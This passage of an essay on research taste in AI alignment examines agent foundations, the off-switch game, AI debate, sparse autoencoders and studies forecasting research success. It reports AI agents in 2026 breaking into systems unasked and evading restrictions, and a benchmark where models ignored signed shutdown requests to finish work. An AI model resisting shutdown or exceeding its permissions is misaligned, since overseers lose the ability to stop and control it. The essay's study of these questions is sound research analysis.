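MIRI itself grew more pessimistic. At the end of 2020 it announced that a newer research programme, begun in 2017 and mostly kept secret, had not made enough progress, and that its leaders were looking for other plans. In January 2024 it said that alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would prioritize policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI thought that nobody was close to a solution, including researchers who took more experimental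 approaches.

In a 2026 retrospective, Richard Ngo blamed the funders. He had taken up agent foundations two years earlier and acknowledged his personal interest. He wrote that Open Philanthropy first ignored MIRI's early warnings because MIRI lacked prestige, then accepted them but still gave most of its money to prestigious institutions, including $30 million to OpenAI. In his view, Open Philanthropy judged agent foundations by the research taste of mainstream researchers, who didn't yet take the problem seriously. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding.

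Ngo's argument from foresight is reasonable, but someone can see a danger early without knowing which mathematics will help with it. One early contributor, whose result on cooperation between programs MIRI had built on, replied that the field has little connection to the AI that companies are building and is valuable as mathematics and philosophy. Ngo also concedes that, as the rival camp predicted, developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In Ngo's view, this shows that such progress was possible but doesn't show which research was wise.

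When a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, Ngo replied that people would have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. A subject can indeed look messy just because nobody understands it yet. But Ngo chose only successes as examples, and people could have made the same argument for Macleay's groups of five, which turned out to be wrong.

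### Kinds of failure

The best defence of this mathematics is that it was never meant to describe how AI would be built. In the exchange with Dewey, Soares listed kinds of failure that MIRI expected whatever the design. Systems would push towards extreme solutions. An objective that matched its designers' intentions in a weak system would no longer match them in a strong one. A system would have reasons to mislead its programmers if their false beliefs helped it achieve its objective.

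Events in 2026 bear some resemblance to that list. AI agents, most of them under test, broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They worked around restrictions when they could have stopped, and sometimes coordinated in ways their developers had not authorized. Someone who thought of AI as a passive tool would not have expected this. Soares wrote the list nine years earlier, so he could not have tailored it to these events.

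The incidents support the warnings more than the theorems. Yudkowsky and others had made the argument about resources and self-preservation in ordinary language years before Turner's proofs. Researchers who favoured experiments had also predicted similar trouble. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Christiano and others published in 2016, warned that systems would find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. The incidents therefore don't favour MIRI's approach over theirs. The agents also didn't need a stable utility function to do damage. They only had to pursue the task in front of them too persistently, which an agent can do in one run and not in the next.

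Some defenders also say that present models are not yet the agents the theory describes, so their erratic mistakes and their failure on Chawla and colleagues' test are not evidence against it. That may be right, but in that case the models' break-ins are not evidence for it either.

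## Have elegant safety proposals held up in tests on real models?

Other alignment researchers made elegant proposals about systems that learn, which are easier to test than ideal agents. One is that a machine has a reason to let people stop it if it is unsure what they want. Another is that a person may be able to judge questions that would otherwise be too hard if two AI systems debate them. A third is that people may be able to read what a network is computing if it stores each concept as a direction in its internal signals.

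### A robot with a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a way to counter an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot gives an action a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

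0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. The two figures match because, when the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that thinks its action is probably good should wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99 per cent sure, it should ignore a human who errs 2 per cent of the time.

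Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot believes, it never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The same reasoning underlies a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The result is elegant because it derives obedience from first principles, without a special rule for off switches, and comes with a proof. It led Stuart Russell, a co-author, to hope for "provably beneficial" AI.

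The original paper also described limits. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot too unsure of what people want, or it won't be much use to them.

### Wrong beliefs about people

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the guarantee fails if the robot's model of human preferences contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward formula one time in ten. In half of those cases, the robot pursues an outcome in which the human loses 50, and it ignores an instruction to shut down because its formula scores that outcome highly. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever instructions the human gives.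 The guarantee can also fail if the robot's prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence) is incorrect.

In this example, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction raises the average to 0.9, until the robot finds a route that avoids the place where the button works. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong.

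*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. That is a fair defence of the framework as a way to think about the problem, but a less convincing defence of the off switch, which people want mainly for when something else has gone wrong.

The game's designers had already seen a similar weakness in it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, shows that a robot will disobey even its first order if none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best choice. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that a robot whose model leaves out things people care about can end up "confidently wrong". The game belongs to a wider family called assistance games, in which a machine and a person share a goal that only the person knows.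 He described these games as mainly an analytical tool and did not think that building them with the techniques of the time would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers people who send misleading signals. An assistant called Rob estimates that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5, so Rob should stop asking once Alice's error rate exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its prior. The robot was made uncertain to avoid having to write down a correct reward, but a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth also points out that the proof assumes a robot that maximizes expected utility, and coherence arguments do not establish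 that trained systems do this.

An assistant may have reason not to always defer, even to a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has file-deletion code that suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version is installed. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks before running the code, the best the human can do is say yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Telling the human which version the code suits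 would solve this case, but Garber and colleagues found that allowing only limited communication can sometimes make the best policy defer less.

Each of these objections is to an assumption about what the robot believes or what the human knows, and none shows an error in the theorem.

### Assistants that learn from corrections

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans the person has in mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced assistants that built little or nothing. The new method extended AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the person's actions and the rewards. With the resulting assistant,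 a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and finished more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant sometimes built walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. The theory predicts this, since the assistant treats a correction as evidence about the goal. But a machine has little reason to resist correction over an extra block, so this is better evidence that assistance games can produce helpful assistants than that they can produce safe ones.

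*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language models that ask users what they mean, with another language model playing the user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms worked well in experiments, but that designing ones that provably learn to play optimally was still an open problem.

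Developers did not build today's leading models as players in an assistance game, and the models do not always stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into the records of half-finished programming tasks. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the source of the tasks, and no model complied every time. Some confirmed the signature but carried on because they had work to finish.

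Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller set of tests without the signature check. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply 23 per cent of the time without the check, but always complied when it could check signatures. It also stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. These results loosely fit the off-switch game, because a signal is worth deferring to only as far as it reliably shows what the right person wants. They don't test the theorem, since nobody has shown that these models reason about human preferences as the game's robot does.

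### Debate and its theorem

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The method works if defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

They supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can only do calculations whose length grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. The judge can settle problems in the class NP with one untrusted adviser who supplies a proof to check, and everything in PSPACE with two advisers who oppose each other and play optimally. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as which player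 can force a win from a given position in Hex on a very large board. Almost all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The judge can settle a large argument without checking all of it because a debate follows only one path through it. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. If the main claim is false, at least one of its ten parts must be false too. The honest debater points to that part, then to a false part of it, and so on until the judge reaches a single claim simple enough to check.

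Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step, then to a call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate is elegant because it has a provable guarantee and applies to any question that people can break into parts. But the guarantee assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a very large number is prime by making a thousand claims, each that no factor lies in a certain range. The honest debater can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, and therefore that at least one of the claims is false. But identifying a false claim means finding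 a factor, which can take impossibly long, so the honest debater can't win.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and Christiano described it in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people.

### A protocol that asks for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to find the hidden error. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to many parts, and Alice cannot reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

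Bob needs only slightly more computing power than Alice, so an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she obfuscates. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 necessary steps is not stable. If Bob gives each step a 99 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, yet Alice can accuse him of being off by only one percentage point on any step. Some correct arguments exist only in this fragile form, and the protocol rejects them.

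The main theorem in the first preprint contained a mistake. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and three of the paper's current authors found the error and fixed it with a different definition. This is the only one of the three proposals in which a theorem failed, even temporarily. The original 2018 theorem is still correct, but its weakness is that it assumes unlimited computing power.

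### What judges do with debates

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It classified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters chose them to support competing answers.

Most later experiments used long stories with difficult multiple-choice questions. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only what they quoted or described. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges one written argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments did not improve the judges' accuracy, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues used experienced human debaters and longer exchanges. Human judges chose the right answer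 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which eases the concern that training debaters to win could teach them to mislead the judge. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues tested such training the same year, using a variant of direct preference optimization. Judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate, whereas training a lone consultant to persuade brought no such improvement.

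These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem very well. The theorem assumes a judge who can see the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it, whereas the judge in the experiments lacked the story, and a debater could often settle a dispute by quoting a sentence from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in 2024, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. That comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, programming and logic questions, where the debaters' advantage was greater ability.

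A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on questions closer to ordinary disagreements. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from AI advisers, and debate made them about 10 per cent more accurate overall than consultancy did. The gain was smaller for people who began with sceptical beliefs. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say that experiments on debate have shown only some positive signs.

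*The Field of AI Alignment* suggests an unflattering reason why there is so much work on debate. In its example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, choose different problems. Alice studies a harder one, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob studies debate, soon has some small results, and keeps getting funded. This could explain why debate is popular, but it doesn't mean that debate is useless. It is still a reason to examine the experiments on debate, few of which involve a question that the judge could not have answered by reading the source.

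### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of all such lists, and the concept is strongly present when the list points far in that direction. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found an early hint of this in simpler word models. When they took the list for "king", subtracted the list for "man" and added the list for "woman", the result was close to the list for "queen".

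A space with 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and a model probably needs many more concepts than that. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small networks to show how a model can fit them in. For example, three concepts can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, a reading along its own arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the network can remove by replacing negative numbers with zero. If all three are present, the arrows add up to zero. This scheme, called superposition, therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning few are present at any one time.

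A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's list of numbers x from a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many entries of f. Each column of D is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to a concept.

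The method is elegant because it makes few assumptions and the same short procedure applies to any layer of any network. Researchers don't have to list the concepts beforehand. Mathematicians had proved that methods of this general kind can recover the original directions if the data are sparse combinations of sufficiently different ones, but no theorem shows that language models meet that condition.

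### Golden Gate Claude and the simple probe

In early work in 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a tiny language model and found directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other recognisable things. The next year, Adly Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using up to 34 million directions. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers artificially increased it, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the direction influenced the model's behaviour as well as matching a pattern in its inputs.

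Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4, but it lost much of the information the model used. When they replaced the model's internal signals with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in the method and released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for public use. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported testing them on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples and is one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. A classifier that used about 20 of the autoencoder's directions did well on familiar requests but clearly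 worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method in situations that should favour it: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and data that changed between training and testing. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for some related jobs, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind study, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

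A linear probe is a direction, so its success is evidence that models store many concepts as directions. There are exceptions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Using autoencoders to find all the directions at once, without labels, worked less well. Part of the problem is the implementation, because the penalty for using many entries can reward an odd division of concepts. For example, a direction for words that begin with S may not respond to one such word because another direction already covers it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large example only 30 per cent of the directions matched. If the model had one true list of concepts and the method could find it, the matches should have been much more common.

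These comparisons understate the usefulness of sparse autoencoders in one respect, because a probe works only if someone knows what to look for and supplies labelled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that other methods are better for acting on known ones. In an experiment Anthropic published the same year, four teams of researchers looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams found it, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped.

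### Pragmatic or ambitious

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a shift to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and proposed to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task with a measurable result, and try the simplest method first. They had found that a beautiful account of a model's internals was a poor sign of progress, because it could be convincing without being useful.

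Gao defended the more ambitious programme the same month. He argued that a real understanding of how a network works should carry over to new situations better than a technique chosen for its score on today's tasks. He also argued that the field was making measurable progress. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which most of the connection strengths were exactly zero. In these models, the parts needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

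Gao's approach changes the network so that the elegant description becomes more accurate, while researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such a description in a network trained for other purposes. Gao's sparse models take far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability. Nobody has yet shown that the method can explain a model as capable as the ones people use.

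## How well can anyone predict which research ideas will work?

AIXI, debate and sparse autoencoders became famous enough for researchers to find out where each one fails. Researchers raise most ideas at a meeting or try them for a month, then drop them without leaving a record. A history of famous ideas therefore can't show how often elegant ideas hold up, however many examples it includes.

### What a list of triumphs leaves out

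The anonymous critic who commented on Altair's essay *Agent foundations* noted that mathematicians have developed some structures purely for their beauty that scientists later needed. The critic thought that non-mathematicians conclude from such stories that elegance strongly predicts usefulness. But this conclusion rests on a selection effect, because the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and nobody tells stories about that part.

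The critic accepted that fairly compact rules describe the physical world extremely well. But infinitely many other compact rules don't, so compactness is weak evidence that a rule is right. In a popular story, Einstein was asked what he would do if observations contradicted general relativity, and he said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. The critic pointed out that this is only one story, and that it comes from physics, which may be a poor model for other subjects.

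An invented example shows how badly a list of successes can mislead. Suppose researchers tried 1,000 ideas, with these results:

| | Held up | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Not elegant | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

One idea in twenty held up in each row, so elegance didn't predict success. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because 40 per cent of both the successes and the failures were elegant. Now suppose textbooks describe 18 of the 20 elegant successes, because they are a pleasure to teach, and only 6 of the other 30. A student would count 18 elegant ideas among 24 successes and conclude that elegance is an excellent sign. A complete list of successes wouldn't correct the mistake, because the student also needs to know how many of the failures were elegant.

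Opponents of elegance make the same mistake when, like Sutton and LeCun, they list only favourable examples.

Aysja, who defended Altair, agreed that there are selection effects but replied that most experiments are forgotten too, so a high failure rate isn't an objection to theory in particular. Aysja also argued that failure rates don't measure how much each success is worth. If each elegant success in the table were worth ten times as much as each of the others, the elegant ideas would yield an average of 0.5 units of value each and the rest 0.05. Researchers should then strongly prefer elegant ideas, even though they fail just as often.

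The critic answered that failed experiments are science working as intended, because they show people which ideas to drop. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no such way to find out that a theory is wrong. Altair thought this was an exaggeration and described constantly worrying about whether assumptions match reality.

Aysja's arithmetic is right, but the estimate of value also depends on what people remember. Relativity and information theory are easier to recall than thousands of small experimental improvements, and nobody has added up the total value of those improvements.

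### Guessing which of two methods will win

We can avoid some of these problems by asking for predictions before the results are known. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same purpose, such as getting a chatbot to break its rules, and the winner was the one that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the model's training data ended.

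Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, also judged 45 of the pairs. The majority verdict of the five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for the trained system. Even the most accurate expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, was right only 60 per cent of the time on average.

The experts got 22 pairs right and the system got 29. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The experts may therefore be somewhat better than a coin toss, and the gap between them and the system may partly be luck. The system's 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that some results are predictable, but the experts did not attempt that set.

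The experts had little taste in common. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority. Five people tossing coins would each agree with their group's majority about 69 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues suspected that people are drawn to ideas with impressive mathematics, and they report that experts often chose the more mathematical idea when the less mathematical one was better. To test their system for the same weakness, they asked a language model to suggest how the ideas the system chose differed from those it rejected. For each suggested difference, such as "uses more advanced mathematics", they split the test pairs into those where the better idea fit the description and those where it did not. A system that always chose the more mathematical idea would get every pair right in the first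 group and do very badly in the second. The trained system scored 79.7 per cent on the first group and 73.8 per cent on the second, so it was not relying much on mathematics.

The system did worse on the same check for complexity in general. It tended to prefer complicated and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to about 61 per cent on pairs where the more complicated idea didn't win. Wen and colleagues consider this bias slight and possibly justified, since complicated ideas may win more often. If they do, simplicity is a weak sign that an idea will do worse on benchmarks. But nobody rated these ideas for elegance, and the pairs are subject to a selection effect, because researchers seldom publish a complicated new method that lost to a simple old one.

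Only a small part of the study avoids that problem. Researchers in an earlier project had implemented 35 unpublished ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and recorded the results whether or not the ideas worked. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

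Much smaller models can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained models with 8 billion parameters. The best reached 77.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. A version that also explained its choices reached about 71 per cent. The task was easier than real forecasting because the training ideas came from the same years as the test ideas, and because they left out pairs with similar scores, which a researcher would find hardest to choose between.

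### Predicting citations and the next papers

Other researchers have tried to predict influence. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they measure by expected citations. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Given only titles, abstracts and dates, their best model picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of test pairs. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training.

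In one published example, the model rated a paper on an optimization algorithm above one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that the algorithm would stay relevant for longer. Generality may therefore help predict citations. But citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, so a predictor could do well just by recognising popular subjects.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models propose the research that people go on to do. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers from the same areas published in 2026. The proposals overlapped with the 2026 papers much less than those papers overlapped with each other. On average, the overlap was 26 per cent as large in the literature cited and 18 per cent as large in ideas. The agents matched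 people's choice of problem much more often than their choice of method.

A proposal that differs from what everyone else does next may still be good, since a whole field can follow a fashion. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. Relative to the papers, the AI proposals scored worst on expected success, and the experts thought least of proposals that resembled no human paper. This is some evidence against the proposals, but it depends on the kind of forecast that Wen and colleagues' experts got right only half the time.

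Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models could test their ideas in experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the published method's improvement.

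In November 2026 the group reported that none of six models that attempted tasks from its own work had met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models that scored highest on the group's index of AI capabilities.

### Three kinds of success

An idea that does well on one outcome, such as benchmark results, citations or lasting use, can do badly on another. DPO lost its early benchmark lead over reinforcement learning but stayed in use because it was convenient. Double descent and grokking have been cited many times but rarely appear in practical applications.

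None of these prediction studies measures lasting use, which is the closest of the three outcomes to whether an idea holds up. Elegance could also affect each outcome differently. A new method derived from first principles might lose its first benchmark comparison because nobody has tuned it yet, gain citations because theorists enjoy extending it, and then either stay in use or disappear. A study of only one of these outcomes could not be used to predict the others.

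### How far reviewers agree

Conference reviewers have an advantage over forecasters because they can read the finished paper. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS had two committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and Wen and colleagues report 75.8 per cent agreement that year.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them, mostly because both would reject the same papers. Agreement on 75.8 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks. If real committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree on 24.2 per cent, the second committee rejects nearly half of the papers the first accepts, or about 12 per cent of all papers.

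Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often the papers had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

This disagreement also affects tests that use reviewers' opinions as the right answers. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and labelled each with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Zhong and colleagues report that language models tend to call proposals sound even when reviewers rated them unsound.

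Alignment researchers often have no result to check a judgment against, so agreement with one another may be the only thing they can measure. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair, except when someone felt strongly confident afterwards, in which case it was 68 per cent.

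Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The researchers agreed with one another on 77 per cent of these, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their preference 60 per cent of the time. Experienced people therefore seem to share a sense of which proposals are clearly better, but only in a selected minority of cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have agreed on the wrong ones.

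### The missing study

No published study appears to have rated machine learning ideas for elegance before the results were known and then checked which ideas worked. The closest is *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model scored proposed research directions, mostly in quantum research, on six criteria that include generality and parsimony. Seven researchers then chose between pairs of proposals, and some made opposite choices about the same pair. But the reference scores for the criteria also came from language models, and Fan and colleagues did not check whether the parsimonious or general directions worked better.

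A proper test would start with written proposals, such as fellowship applications or a laboratory's internal plans, collected before anyone runs an experiment. Several raters would score each proposal separately for few assumptions, generality, symmetry, provable guarantees and derivation from first principles. They would also rate how familiar the idea felt, because the fluency theory implies that people mistake familiarity for elegance. They would then estimate each proposal's chance of success, so that the organisers could check whether adding the elegance scores makes an expert's overall guess more accurate.

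People who had not seen the ratings would record the outcomes after one, three and five years, using criteria fixed at the start. They would compare each method with a well-tuned alternative, count its citations and find out whether anyone besides its inventors still used it. They would have to include abandoned ideas. Elegant ideas might attract more work, which could make them succeed more often whatever their merits. To separate the effect of extra work from that of merit, the organisers could choose some proposals at random and give each the same budget.

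The number of ideas needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half the ideas are elegant, and let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the shares of elegant and other ideas that hold up. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

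If 15 per cent of elegant ideas and 10 per cent of the others hold up, the study needs about 683 ideas in each group, or roughly 1,370 in total. That difference gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.24. If elegance doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, about 390 ideas would be enough. Testing all five kinds of elegance, with a stricter 1 per cent threshold for each, would raise the total from 1,370 to about 2,000.

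Unreliable ratings would increase the number of ideas needed further. If raters put a fifth of each group's ideas in the wrong group, the apparent success rates would be 14 and 11 per cent instead of 15 and 10, and the study would need about 3,800 ideas. Using several raters for each proposal would therefore be worth the extra time. Baig and colleagues allowed their researchers about six minutes per proposal, and at that speed four people could each rate 1,370 proposals in a combined total of about 550 hours.

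Carrying out the ideas would take far more work. At 103 hours each, 1,370 ideas would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. The organisers would probably have to follow projects that people were going to do anyway, and pay for only a small random sample of the ideas.

A quicker version could use old submissions to ICLR, which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. People rating these ideas now would often know which ones had succeeded, but a language model whose training data ended in 2021 could rate submissions from 2022 with no record of their outcomes. The archive would still leave out ideas that people gave up on after a month, because it contains only those that somebody finished and wrote up.

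## How much weight research taste should give to elegance

Without such a study, nobody knows how strong a sign elegance is. But researchers can work out how far a sign of a given strength should change their minds, and compare that with what they would learn from a quick experiment.

### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10 per cent of ideas hold up, and elegance appears in 40 per cent of those and 25 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio of elegance is then 40/25, or 1.6. By Bayes's rule,

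new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

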